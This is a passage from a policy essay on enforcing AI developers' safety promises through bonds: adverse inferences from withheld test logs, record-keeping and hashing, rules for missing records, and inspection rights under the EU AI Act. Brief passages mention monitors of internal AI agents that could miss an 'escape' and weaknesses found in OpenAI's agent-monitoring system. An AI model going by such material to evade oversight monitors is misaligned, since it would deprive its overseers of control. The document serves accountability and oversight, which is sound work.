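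Confidentiality can be a satisfactory explanation for withholding records. Article 9 requires the tribunal to exclude evidence if it finds compelling grounds of commercial or technical confidentiality, but the tribunal can also arrange for the party to produce the evidence under confidentiality protections. Van Houtte argues in *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitration* (2009) that a valid confidentiality objection rules out an adverse inference, because it gives the tribunal another explanation for the refusal.

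The rules contain almost no guidance on when to draw an inference. Jeremy Sharpe filled part of the gap by studying the awards of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, and identified five conditions:

- The party asking for the inference has produced all the supporting evidence it can get.
- The other party has access to the missing evidence.
- The inference is reasonable, fits the known facts and matches what the missing evidence would probably contain.
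- The party asking has some initial evidence of its claim.
- The other party knows, or should know, that it has to produce evidence in reply.

A watchdog that had only a suspicion would not meet this standard, even if the developer refused every request for records. It might meet the standard with a former contractor's screenshot of an unfinished test, if the tribunal had ordered the developer to produce the full log.

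Tribunals also have to limit what they infer. Van Houtte gives the example of a company that withholds board minutes in which it supposedly acknowledged a debt. The tribunal can infer that the company admitted owing something, but not how much. A tribunal could infer from a missing run log that a test was unfinished, but not that the developer had completed exactly 310 tasks or that its executives knew. If OpenAI did refuse to give California details of its incidents, a court might infer that some were serious, but it couldn't work out how many.

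Tribunals have drawn inferences from withheld records in disputes similar to one over a safety test. In a 1996 award that van Houtte quotes, a company withheld files that would have shown when it experimented with another firm's trade secrets. After a formal request and a warning, the tribunal inferred that the experiments had begun before three of the secrets became public. An arbitrator could apply the same reasoning to a developer that withholds records of when it ran an evaluation.

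A tribunal can draw an inference even on a point where the claimant has no evidence. Greenberg and Lautenschlager describe a dispute, adapted from a real award, over ten shipments of raw materials. According to the seller's laboratory reports, all ten met the contract's standard. The buyer had tested only the last four, which fell far short, and had already mixed and resold the rest. When the seller refused to produce the documents behind its reports, the tribunal inferred that all ten shipments were substandard. An AI developer could face a similar inference if outsiders retested four of its models, found that the published scores were wrong, and could not get the original runs for six others.

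But a claimant who wins an order for documents may still get neither the documents nor an inference from their absence. In a case that reached the Singapore High Court in 2008, an arbitral tribunal ordered a company to produce technical documents. The company said they were confidential under a contract with a third party. The tribunal rejected that objection and confirmed its order, but the company still refused. In its final award, the tribunal nevertheless decided the company had a satisfactory excuse and drew no inference. The claimant lost the arbitration, and the court declined to overturn the result because both sides had been able to argue the point. An AI developer with secrecy clauses in its contracts with customers or evaluators could try the same excuse.

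### How often do tribunals draw the inference?

Greenberg and Lautenschlager studied 33 International Chamber of Commerce arbitration awards from between 2004 and 2010 in which a party had asked for an adverse inference. The awards contained 36 such requests. Tribunals drew an inference in 12 instances, and in seven of those it decided the outcome. In 20 others, the tribunal said it could reach its conclusion without one.

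The sample is small and old, but there is little sign that arbitrators have become more willing to draw adverse inferences. The American Arbitration Association's *How Complex Evidence Is Testing International Arbitration* advises parties that such inferences are "rarely decisive." The published record may understate their influence, though. Van Houtte suspects that arbitrators often draw them without admitting it in their awards, since a party's obstruction can affect how they see the whole case.

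Requests for an inference have the best chance when they are specific. All 12 successful requests followed an order to produce documents, and most concerned particular documents rather than a general complaint about the other side's disclosure. An order may not always be essential, however. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *will adverse inferences help make document production international arbitration efficient* (2017) discusses a ruling in which the Paris Court of Appeal accepted an inference without an order. The claimant had clearly and precisely requested audit reports, and the other side had not objected.

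Arbitrators are cautious about drawing adverse inferences partly because a court may set aside an award if the losing party had no fair chance to respond. Greenberg and Lautenschlager therefore recommend warning the party first. The Paris court did not require the tribunal to invite comments on the inference, but a warning takes little effort and may persuade the developer to hand over the log.

Duggal (2019), in *Principles of evidence in investor-state arbitration*, gives another reason for restraint. Arbitration depends on consent, and parties are unlikely to agree to a system in which aggressive inferences produce many false findings of liability. The same concern applies to voluntary bonds, which also depend on consent.

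### Canada's refusal at the World Trade Organization

International courts have long made some allowance for a party whose opponent controls the evidence. After mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the United Kingdom sued Albania at the International Court of Justice. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the court held that the victim in such a situation should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact." Duggal stresses that this does not lower the standard of proof. The inference and the other evidence together must still meet it.

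In 1999, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on *Canada–Aircraft*, in which Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidizing sales of its regional jets. The panel hearing the case had asked for the terms on which Canada's export credit agency financed one sale, and Canada refused outright to provide them.

The Appellate Body rejected Canada's argument that it did not have to give the panel any information until Brazil had made out an initial case. A panel may need a document to judge whether the claimant has a case, and a party that could decide that question itself would control the panel's investigation. An AI developer might make Canada's argument when a claimant has only fragments of evidence, and it could be answered the same way.

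Canada also claimed that the panel's procedures for protecting business secrets were inadequate. This was a weak excuse, because Canada had proposed the procedures itself and the panel had made only one change to them.

The Appellate Body held that a panel may draw an adverse inference from such a refusal. It described the inference as a conclusion drawn from the facts, not a penalty, and urged panels to warn parties of the risk. Canada had broken its duty to provide the information and had no good excuse, and the Appellate Body said that in the panel's place it "might well have concluded" that the missing information would have hurt Canada's case. But the panel had been free to decide otherwise, so its finding that Brazil had not proved its claim stood.

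A different WTO procedure uses firmer wording. For some disputes over the effects of subsidies, the subsidies agreement provides that a panel "should draw adverse inferences" when a party doesn't cooperate. The drafters of a bond could go further and write "must," as long as they specify which refusals by the developer trigger the inference and which fact the adjudicator then infers.

### When undocumented practices score zero

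Public scorecards of safety frameworks apply an informal version of this reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, giving a company zero on any criterion its framework did not mention. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was graded.

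The scorers ignored other documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. For example, Anthropic had described open-ended tests for unknown dangers in a 2022 paper, but a reader can't tell from the paper whether the company ran them regularly or only once.

A zero is a fair grade for what a company promises in its framework. If the framework contains no commitment to internal audits, the public can't hold the company to one. But a zero is much weaker as evidence of what the company does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company with strong internal practices and sparse documentation. They argue that companies should document these practices publicly, and that the resulting legal exposure is part of the accountability a framework is supposed to provide.

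That is a good reason for companies to write more down, but it doesn't make silence a reliable sign of neglect. Under SB 53, a company that adds a practice to its framework risks a penalty if it falls short, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving out a practice the company nearly always follows. As in the cost example, good performers then have a reason to stay silent.

A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that the practice is missing when disclosure would be easy and harmless. A company that has an executive responsible for risk can easily keep a commitment to name that person without revealing secrets, so if its framework doesn't mention one, there may well be none. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief, so omitting it is much weaker evidence that the protections are missing.

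An adjudicator has even less reason to treat a zero as evidence of breach, because the developer probably never promised a practice that its framework doesn't mention. The scoring also gives a company credit for promises even if it doesn't keep them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

### How much should a refusal cost the developer?

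Suppose an adjudicator orders a developer to produce the log of the 400-task test, offers to protect its secrets and warns it of the consequences of refusing, and the developer still refuses. The adjudicator could infer that the test was unfinished when the developer released the model, but the claimant would still have to prove the terms of the promise and that it covered this model. According to Greenberg and Lautenschlager, a tribunal sitting in Paris in 2004 took this approach, explaining that an inference about one fact does not automatically establish the other elements of a claim. Another tribunal refused to calculate damages from an inference alone.

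Inferring one fact can change the result. In the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex example, the claimant narrowly lost because the probability that the model both had long-range autonomy and lacked the safeguards was 49 percent. If OpenAI refused to produce its logs of long sessions, and the adjudicator therefore raised the probability of autonomy from 70 to 90 percent, the probability of both would rise to 63 percent. The claimant would still have to show that the safeguards were missing, but would now win under the preponderance standard.

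An adjudicator could instead infer the breach itself from the refusal. If the developer promised to finish a named test, this is almost the same as inferring that the test was unfinished. If it promised to monitor AI agents adequately, inferring a breach is much harder to justify. The developer might withhold its monitoring logs because the monitor was off, because it missed an escape, or because the logs contain something embarrassing but unrelated. *Some Normative Inferences about Inferences in International Arbitration* concludes that the logic is strongest when the only reasonable explanation is that the evidence would have hurt the party withholding it. A developer can't rebut an inference as vague as one described in Greenberg and Lautenschlager's article. The tribunal in that case drew a "negative inference of a general nature" from missing documents, and it was unclear which of its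 findings this had affected.

A bond could also make forfeiture automatic when the developer fails to produce a record that would clear it. The adjudicator would not have to work out what the failure meant, because the aim would be to make withholding a record worse for the developer than disclosing it. In the example where half of the compliant developers with clearing records withhold them, silence raises the probability of breach to only 31 percent, so the claimant would lose against all 20 developers in breach under the preponderance standard. With $100 million at stake, the 36 compliant developers that were protecting secrets would probably produce their records. All 20 developers in breach would then forfeit their bonds, but eight compliant developers that have no record would wrongly forfeit theirs too.

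That result is good in theory, but it depends on the developers being free to disclose and on their secrets being worth less than the bond. A contract or a national security rule might forbid disclosure. A claimant that would receive the money would also have a reason to demand whatever the developer is least able to hand over.

American trade officials can apply a harsh rule of this kind, called "adverse facts available", to foreign companies they consider uncooperative when setting duties to offset subsidies. According to Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO finds U.S. wrongly applies adverse facts available in win for Canada*, a WTO panel found that the officials had improperly raised duties by applying the rule to alleged subsidies that companies had not disclosed. A bond with automatic forfeiture would invite similar disputes over whether the developer had refused to cooperate.

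A mandatory inference about one fact would achieve much of the same effect with less risk. The bond's terms could require the adjudicator to treat a fact as proved against the developer if the developer refuses to produce a specific record that would settle it. The rule would apply only after an order, an offer of protection and a written warning, and the developer could still rebut the inference with other evidence. If the developer had promised to finish a named test and did so, it would usually produce the log rather than lose on the central fact.

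The eight compliant developers with no record would be safe under this rule, because they would have nothing to withhold. A developer in breach could try to escape the rule by claiming to have no log, unless the bond also required it to keep one.

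## What records should be kept, and what follows if they are missing?

California's SB 53 does not require a developer to keep its evaluation runs. In American litigation, the duty to preserve evidence normally begins only when a party is in a lawsuit or can foresee one. A developer that deletes its test logs every 30 days could therefore destroy the best evidence of a skipped test before anyone complains, without breaking either rule. A bond or contract can close this gap by listing the records the developer must keep.

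### What a developer should keep

| Record | What the developer should keep | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Every version, with the dates it was in force | Which promise applied on the day of the release |
| Evaluation | The tasks, tools, time limits and number of attempts, and the model's full answers | Whether the team ran the whole test as promised |
| Model checkpoint | A saved copy of the released weights, with the prompts, tools and filters that surrounded them | Whether a new test gives a similar result |
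| Safeguards | Every change to a filter or monitor, with the time and the person who made it | Whether a promised filter was on during an incident |
| Approval | Who approved the release, when, and what evidence they had | Whether the promised committee decided before the release |

The model's full answers matter because a score can hide problems with the test. If 12 of 400 tasks crashed and the team left them out, the percentage might look normal, but the record of answers would have 12 gaps.

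Checkpoints are cheap to store. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Security is a bigger concern, because each extra copy is another that could be stolen, so the developer should keep the copy encrypted and offline. It needs to save only the version it released and, if that was different, the version it tested, rather than the thousands of checkpoints that training produces. A model's outputs are partly random, so a new test won't reproduce the old answers exactly, and the adjudicator should compare success rates.

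The developer should keep all these records at least until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

### How a hash fixes a record

A developer can use a *cryptographic hash* to prove that it hasn't changed a log since the test, without showing the log to anyone in the meantime. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to make another file that produces the same string.

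When the test ends, the developer calculates the hash of the log and sends the hash to a third party, which records the date. If a dispute arises a year later, the developer gives the log to the adjudicator, who calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the log has not changed since the developer hashed it.

The third party can't reconstruct the log from the hash, so it learns nothing about any working attacks the log contains. This doesn't hold for very short records. If a file contains only a score out of 15, anyone with the hash can hash the 16 possible scores and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

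A lodged hash also makes silence more informative, because the developer can't plausibly claim later that it never had the file.

But a hash doesn't show that a record was true when the developer made it. An engineer could invent a log, hash it and lodge the result. It also doesn't show that the records are complete, since a developer could run a test five times and lodge only the best run. The bond could require a numbered hash of the settings before each run and another of the results afterward, so that an abandoned run would leave a visible gap, but a team could still run the test secretly first. Nobody can recover a deleted file from its hash, so the third party should hold encrypted copies of the most important records.

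### Disputes over the text of the promise

Even the wording of a public commitment needs its own record, as Zhu (2026) showed in *Silent Revision*. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks, recorded a SHA-256 hash of each file, and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader of the developer's own changelog or announcement would have learned about it.

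Developers had published an account of the changes for eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and the accounts did not properly identify 64 percent of them. For 34 percent of the changes, the account pointed to the general area without explaining what had changed, and for 30 percent it didn't mention even the general area. Across all 12 revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

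In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. The second version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned this change.

AI models did much of the coding in the study, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. When Zhu had disputed cases coded again, one figure fell only from 67 to 64 percent, but the other fell from 53 to 30 percent. The 30 percent figure therefore depends much more on how generously one reads a vague announcement. Counting by section of the document instead of by commitment lowers the 64 percent figure to 49 percent.

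A version number may not be enough to establish what a developer promised, because two genuine copies of the same version can differ. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but two changes to Meta's version 1.1 mattered. Meta deleted wording that had applied the framework to models that only matched the most advanced ones. It also changed the trigger for withholding a release from a "catastrophic outcome" to a "threat scenario."

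Older versions can also disappear. Anthropic published a changelog for its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, but the three earlier versions were no longer on its website when Zhu looked for them, so readers couldn't check the changelog against the earlier text.

SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu points out that a developer can satisfy both without listing each commitment it altered. The parties to a bond can avoid this problem by attaching the framework and its hash, and agreeing that a new version takes effect only when the developer submits it with a marked-up comparison. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced, the markings showed all five material changes, while the developer's prose summaries omitted two.

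### Three rules for missing records

Suppose the developer has listed its records and specified what each must contain, but the log of the 400-task test is missing. Courts have several rules for missing records, and they lead to different results.

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules covers lost electronic records. *Amended Rule 37(e)* explains that the rule applies when a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice." For example, the court might let the jury hear about the deletion.

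The most severe measures require a finding that the party *intended* to deprive its opponent of the information. Gross negligence is not enough, as the US District Court for the District of Maryland confirmed in *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc*. If intent is found, the judge may presume that the lost records were unfavorable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

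The change was deliberate. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) notes that several federal appeals courts had accepted negligence as grounds for an adverse inference, and the new rule did not change the law on physical evidence. CloudNine describes how the change affected NuVasive, which had lost text messages from four employees. A judge approved an adverse inference against NuVasive in October 2015, two months before the new rule took effect. NuVasive asked him to reconsider, and he withdrew the inference because he had not found that the company meant to destroy evidence.

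The intent requirement protects a company that loses a log by mistake, since the log might have helped its case. But intent is hard to prove, and a developer can avoid the question of intent by deleting everything on a schedule before a dispute begins. The preservation letter that 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI in August makes it easier to show when OpenAI's duty to preserve records began, but such a letter doesn't help recover logs that a company has already deleted.

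The US Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co* (1946) is more favorable to claimants. Workers at a Michigan pottery plant sued for unpaid time, including time spent walking from the time clocks to their benches and getting ready. The law required employers to record working hours, but the plant had no accurate record of this time. A lower court had dismissed the case partly because the workers could offer only an estimated average.

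The Supreme Court thought this would reward employers for keeping bad records. It held that workers must first prove they did work that the employer didn't properly pay them for. They can then show how much work they did by "just and reasonable inference." If the employer can't produce a precise figure or show that the inference is unreasonable, the court may award an approximate sum.

The workers still had to prove that they had done unpaid work. They won on walking and preparation time but lost on waiting time, because they hadn't shown that the company made them wait. Congress later changed the law on walking time, but courts still use the rule about records. The Fifth Circuit applied it in *United States Department of Labor v. Five Star Automatic Fire Protection, L.L.C* (2021). The US Department of Justice describes another case in which an employer falsified its payroll records and the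 court accepted a government officer's estimate of the wages owed to 28 employees.

In cases against AI developers, the pottery rule would be most useful for promises that last for months. Suppose a developer promises to keep a monitor on all year and forfeits $100,000 for each day it is off. The developer has logs for only 60 days, and they show that the monitor was off on three of those days. The adjudicator could infer that it was also off for about 5 percent of the other 305 days, or roughly 15 more, and order a forfeiture of about $1.8 million. The developer could rebut this inference by showing that all three failures happened during a single move between data centers. The rule doesn't help a claimant who can't prove that the monitor was ever off.

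Under section 630h(3) of the German Civil Code, if a doctor did not record an important measure that a patient's condition required, or did not keep the patient's file, the court presumes that the doctor did not carry out the measure. The patient doesn't have to show that the doctor meant to hide anything. The doctor can rebut the presumption, for example with a nurse's testimony.

The presumption works because doctors have a clear duty to keep records. Altmeyer's *Patient rights act* explains that they must make entries close to the time of treatment and that any correction must leave the original text visible. An expert opinion for SoVD, a German social welfare association, proposed adding a rule that if the file describes a step that would have been a mistake, the court should presume the doctor took it. A bond could treat test results the same way, so a developer whose own log shows a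 score above the limit would have to prove the log wrong.

Applied to a missing test log, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | When it applies | What the adjudicator may conclude | What the claimant must still prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 37(e), severest measures | The developer lost the log in order to keep it from the claimant | The log would have hurt the developer | The duty to preserve the log, and the developer's intent |
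| *Mt. Clemens* | The developer had to keep the log and did not | The approximate extent of the breach | That there was a breach |
| Section 630h(3) | The developer had to record the test and did not | The test did not happen | That the developer had promised the test |

The German rule suits promises to run a named test or obtain a named approval, because a developer that did the work should have a record of it. The rule also becomes more accurate when a bond spells out the record-keeping duty. In the earlier example, 90 percent of compliant developers had a record that cleared them, and a presumption against developers without one would be right 71 percent of the time. If the duty raised that share to 98 percent, the presumption would be right about 93 percent of the time. This assumes that developers in breach don't forge logs.

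### Google's deleted chats

The litigation over Google's Play Store shows how much the consequences of missing records can depend on the court. Google's internal chat system had long deleted many employees' messages after 24 hours. When Epic Games, state attorneys general and others sued, Google had a duty to preserve relevant messages. It left almost 360 employees to decide for themselves which chats to keep, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Violated Order to Save Evidence, Antitrust Judge Says* (2023).

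*Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* records Google's response that it had taken reasonable steps. Google also argued that the plaintiffs couldn't explain why the chats would contain anything missing from the contracts, emails and strategy documents it had produced. That argument is hard to refute when nobody can read the chats, which is a good reason not to put the whole burden of proving harm on the party that never had them.

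Judge James Donato rejected Google's defense. Courthouse News reported that he accepted the company had been free to choose any retention period for its chats, but judged it on its conduct after the lawsuits began. He found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve the chats and chose a permissive instruction, which allowed jurors to infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google but didn't require them to. Epic won at trial in December 2023. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody knows how much the instruction contributed.

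In the US government's case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta imposed no sanction for similar deletions. According to JD Supra's *Antitrust Sanctions*, this was because he had found enough evidence of an antitrust violation without the chats and because Google's intent was irrelevant to the monopolization claims. He still criticized the practice of leaving preservation to employees and warned that Google "may not be so lucky in the next one," according to Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024).

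Mehta's approach is sensible if the only purpose of a sanction is to correct the result of the case, but it may let a company delete evidence without penalty if its opponent wins anyway. A bond could avoid this by making the loss of a listed record a separate breach, with a fixed forfeiture of, say, $5 million.

A developer whose log is missing must forfeit a fixed sum and also be presumed to have skipped the test. If the forfeiture were the only consequence, a developer that stood to lose $100 million over a skipped test would rather delete the log and pay $5 million.

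The list of records should also cover staff chats in which managers approve a release or discuss an unfinished test. Otherwise, a developer could discuss its most revealing decisions on a system that deletes messages overnight.

### The altered data from the Moscow laboratory

A forged record can be worse than a missing one because it can clear someone who is guilty or implicate someone who is innocent. This nearly happened in the dispute behind *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)*, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided in 2020. Investigators had found that the Moscow anti-doping laboratory reported Russian athletes' positive drug tests as negative. In September 2018, WADA reinstated RUSADA as compliant with world anti-doping rules, on the condition that RUSADA obtain the laboratory's authentic data by the end of the year.

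WADA's team copied 23 terabytes of data in January 2019. Its experts found that someone had been altering the system in the weeks before the visit and during it. On December 17, someone set the system's clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 database backups, overwrote the empty disk space with zeros so that nobody could recover deleted files, and then erased the logs of these commands. Almost 20,000 more files and folders disappeared in the first nine days of January.

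Someone had also forged messages between laboratory staff. In the genuine version of one exchange, an employee tells a colleague that "we will soon be giving it." In the forged version, two scientists discuss a scheme to get money from athletes by making clean samples look dirty. One of the two was Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director, who had exposed the doping program.

WADA could compare the messages with a copy of the database that a whistleblower had given it in 2017. RUSADA objected that nobody could verify the copy and that WADA had withheld some of its files. The arbitrators first looked for evidence that didn't depend on the copy. WADA's experts had recovered deleted fragments from the laboratory's disks that contained the original wording of three altered messages. The fragments proved those alterations and supported the authenticity of the whistleblower's copy,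 so the arbitrators could use the copy to establish the rest.

RUSADA argued that the system administrator had only been fixing technical faults. He said the same in a written statement but did not appear for questioning, reportedly because of pneumonia, and the arbitrators gave the statement very little weight. They found that the manipulation was deliberate, both on the balance of probabilities and under the stricter standard of Swiss law.

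WADA did not claim that RUSADA itself had altered anything. Russia's Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory, and RUSADA had no access to the data. The arbitrators still held RUSADA responsible because it had accepted an obligation to deliver authentic data, regardless of who interfered with it. They reasoned that the system would be "toothless" without such strict liability.

The same principle would suit a bond's record-keeping duty. If a cloud company accidentally deletes a developer's test logs, the developer should normally bear the loss, because it chose the cloud company and could have paid for a backup.

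RUSADA's obligation was to deliver the data, so the arbitrators could find a breach without working out what each deleted file contained. This helped WADA but left individual doping cases unresolved. The arbitrators ordered RUSADA to do everything possible to find the authentic data, and Inside the Games reported that RUSADA then insisted it had no jurisdiction over the data. An adjudicator in an AI case could likewise find that a developer had destroyed its records and still not know how dangerous the model was.

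WADA wanted the consequences to last four years, but the arbitrators imposed them for two, and WADA (2021) complained that they had not fully explained why. RUSADA (2021) rejected the findings of manipulation but did not challenge the award.

If the laboratory had lodged hashes of its database with WADA every month from 2011, investigators could have detected the later changes in minutes instead of months. Hashes would not have exposed the original fraud, because the laboratory had entered false results to begin with. Investigators needed the raw output of the testing machines to detect that fraud, just as an adjudicator needs a model's full answers as well as its score.

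### Iraq's undocumented destruction of weapons

Russia's missing data concealed real wrongdoing. Iraq is the opposite warning, because it had destroyed the weapons it later seemed to be hiding.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to have them destroyed under international supervision. That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed many of them without inspectors present, partly to hide how much it had possessed, and kept few records of the destruction. In 1992 it admitted destroying missiles and chemical weapons, but it did not admit to having had a biological weapons program until 1995.

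Inspectors could verify some of Iraq's weapons destruction from what remained. They dug up missile parts and eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. They had much less success with anthrax, which can't be identified item by item. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 liters and destroyed it all in 1991. In January 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had provided no convincing evidence of the destruction.

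The United States and its allies invaded two months later, citing the unaccounted-for weapons among their reasons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterward, found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining bulk biological agents in the early 1990s.

The German presumption would have produced the wrong answer about Iraq. Iraq had a duty to document the destruction of its weapons and did not, so a court would have presumed that it never destroyed them. The presumption is safer in medicine because a doctor who gives a treatment rarely has a reason to conceal it. Iraq wanted to conceal the destruction because revealing it would also have revealed that the weapons had existed.

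Requiring proof of intent would not have prevented the error, since Iraq meant to deceive the inspectors. An adjudicator could fairly have inferred that the missing records would have shown more weapons in 1991 than Iraq had declared, but it would have been a mistake to infer that Iraq still had them 12 years later. The *Mt. Clemens* rule would have prevented that mistake, because it requires proof of a violation before anyone estimates its extent. Iraq would still have been in breach for destroying the weapons without supervision.

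An AI developer could end up in a similar position if it promises to delete a dangerous model. Anthropic's safety policy once included a commitment to delete model weights in some circumstances, but Zhu found that Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026. Suppose a developer makes such a promise about a model that can design biological weapons. If its engineers delete the weights and also delete the access logs, because the logs show that dozens of people could have copied the model, the developer will have kept its promise but destroyed the evidence that it did.

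The developer's best protection is to have an independent expert list every known copy of the model, check each one against the model's hash and watch the engineers delete it. The expert couldn't rule out a secret copy, but the developer would have proof that it deleted the copies on the list.

If no one witnessed the deletion, the developer should be able to use other evidence. The cloud provider may have its own deletion records, storage bills may show a sudden drop, and the adjudicator can interview the engineers separately. The adjudicator should specify in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise, the developer could be required to prove that no copy exists anywhere, which is impossible.

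The bond's terms should also limit what the adjudicator can presume. A developer with missing deletion records could forfeit the fixed amount for poor record-keeping, but the missing records alone shouldn't prove that it still has the model. The claimant should have to show some evidence of a surviving copy, such as recent use of the model, before the developer risks the rest of its bond. The stronger presumption can still apply to a promised test, because a developer that ran the test has much less reason to hide that it did. If it lost the log by accident, it may be able to repeat the test on the saved checkpoint. A good result would not prove that it ran the original test on time, but it would show that the model was below the promised limit.

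The developer should have to report a lost record within a few days of discovering the loss. Backups may still exist then, and the engineers will remember more than they would a year later.

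## How can an adjudicator compel disclosure and still protect secrets?

A developer may keep all the records it promised to keep but refuse to hand them over. The adjudicator's options then depend mostly on whether it is a court, a regulator or a private panel. A court gets its powers from procedural law and a regulator from its statute, but a private panel has few powers beyond those the developer agreed to when it posted the bond.

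### Courts, regulators and private panels

In a US federal court, a claimant gets records through *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant material. The claimant can demand documents, send written questions and question employees under oath. It can also ask to inspect, test or sample electronic information, which might include running a new test on a saved model. If the developer refuses, the judge can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. The claimant can also subpoena outsiders, such as the cloud company whose usage records show whether the developer's computers were in use on the night of a test.

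The hard part for the claimant is reaching discovery, because it must first file a complaint with enough facts to make a breach plausible. A judge will usually dismiss one based only on suspicion. Once discovery begins, the judge also limits requests to what is proportionate. A request for the log of a named test and the messages about it from the week before release would have a good chance, but one for every message about safety would probably fail.

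A regulator can demand records before it has evidence of a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency may do so just to assure itself that a company is obeying the law, as long as the demand is relevant, reasonably definite and within the agency's authority. But an American agency usually needs a court to enforce its subpoena, so a company can gain months by answering narrowly, as California alleges OpenAI did.

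An arbitral tribunal can order the developer to produce records, because the developer signed the arbitration agreement, but it has less power over outsiders. The Federal Arbitration Act lets arbitrators summon anyone to a hearing and make them bring documents, and a court can enforce the summons. Several federal appeals courts have held, however, that arbitrators can't make outsiders hand over documents before the hearing. Private tribunals abroad get even less help from US courts, because the Supreme Court held in *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022) that a law allowing those courts to gather evidence for foreign tribunals does not cover private arbitration. If the developer and its cloud provider are in the United States, the arbitration should be there too.

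A panel of experts that is not an arbitral tribunal can't summon anyone. It depends entirely on the contract.

### Inspection rights to put in the bond

A bond's terms should therefore list the inspection rights in detail. The table shows how these rights apply to the dispute over the 400-task hacking test.

| Right | What it would allow in the dispute |
|---|---|
| Records | The adjudicator gets the full log, the release approval and the staff messages about the test within 10 days |
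| Model | A neutral expert runs the saved checkpoint with the prompts, tools and filters it had at release |
| Staff | The expert interviews the manager who recalls that the team finished the test overnight, without the manager's superiors present |
| Outside companies | The cloud provider supplies its usage records for that night |
| Experts | The adjudicator chooses the expert and pays the fee from money the developer deposited with the bond |
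| Return visits | The expert comes back to check that the developer has fixed a problem |
| Duration | The rights last until the deadline for claims has passed, even if the developer withdraws its framework |

To make the right to outside records effective, the developer can sign an authorization in advance that lets the cloud provider release them without a summons. The developer should also agree not to sign confidentiality clauses that would block disclosure to the adjudicator. Otherwise it could use those clauses to resist disclosure, as the company in the Singapore case did successfully.

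Return visits matter because developers often report that they have fixed a problem before anyone has checked. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report on a three-week exercise inside OpenAI by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The groups found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, as that system existed on and before July 21, the day OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

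Such broad rights would be dangerous if anyone could use them at will. The adjudicator should be able to use them only for a random check or after a claimant has met one of the bond's triggers, and only for the promise in dispute.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more direct powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, which it has been able to use since August 2, 2026. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must explain the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the possible fine. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible if their answer is incomplete or misleading.

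The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance. The office can also evaluate it to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, including source code.

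Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, evaluators may get access to a model's weights, which Article 92 does not mention. They may also get access to the infrastructure that hosts the model and be able to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. Their access can be as broad as that of the provider's employees.

A bond should copy two of the regulation's rules, which deal with less obvious kinds of obstruction. The first bars the provider from imposing constraints that materially impede the evaluation and lets the Commission set minimum speeds. Without such a rule, a developer could grant access through a connection so slow that 400 tasks would take a year. The second lets the Commission require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because a developer that could read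 their questions might adjust the model to pass.

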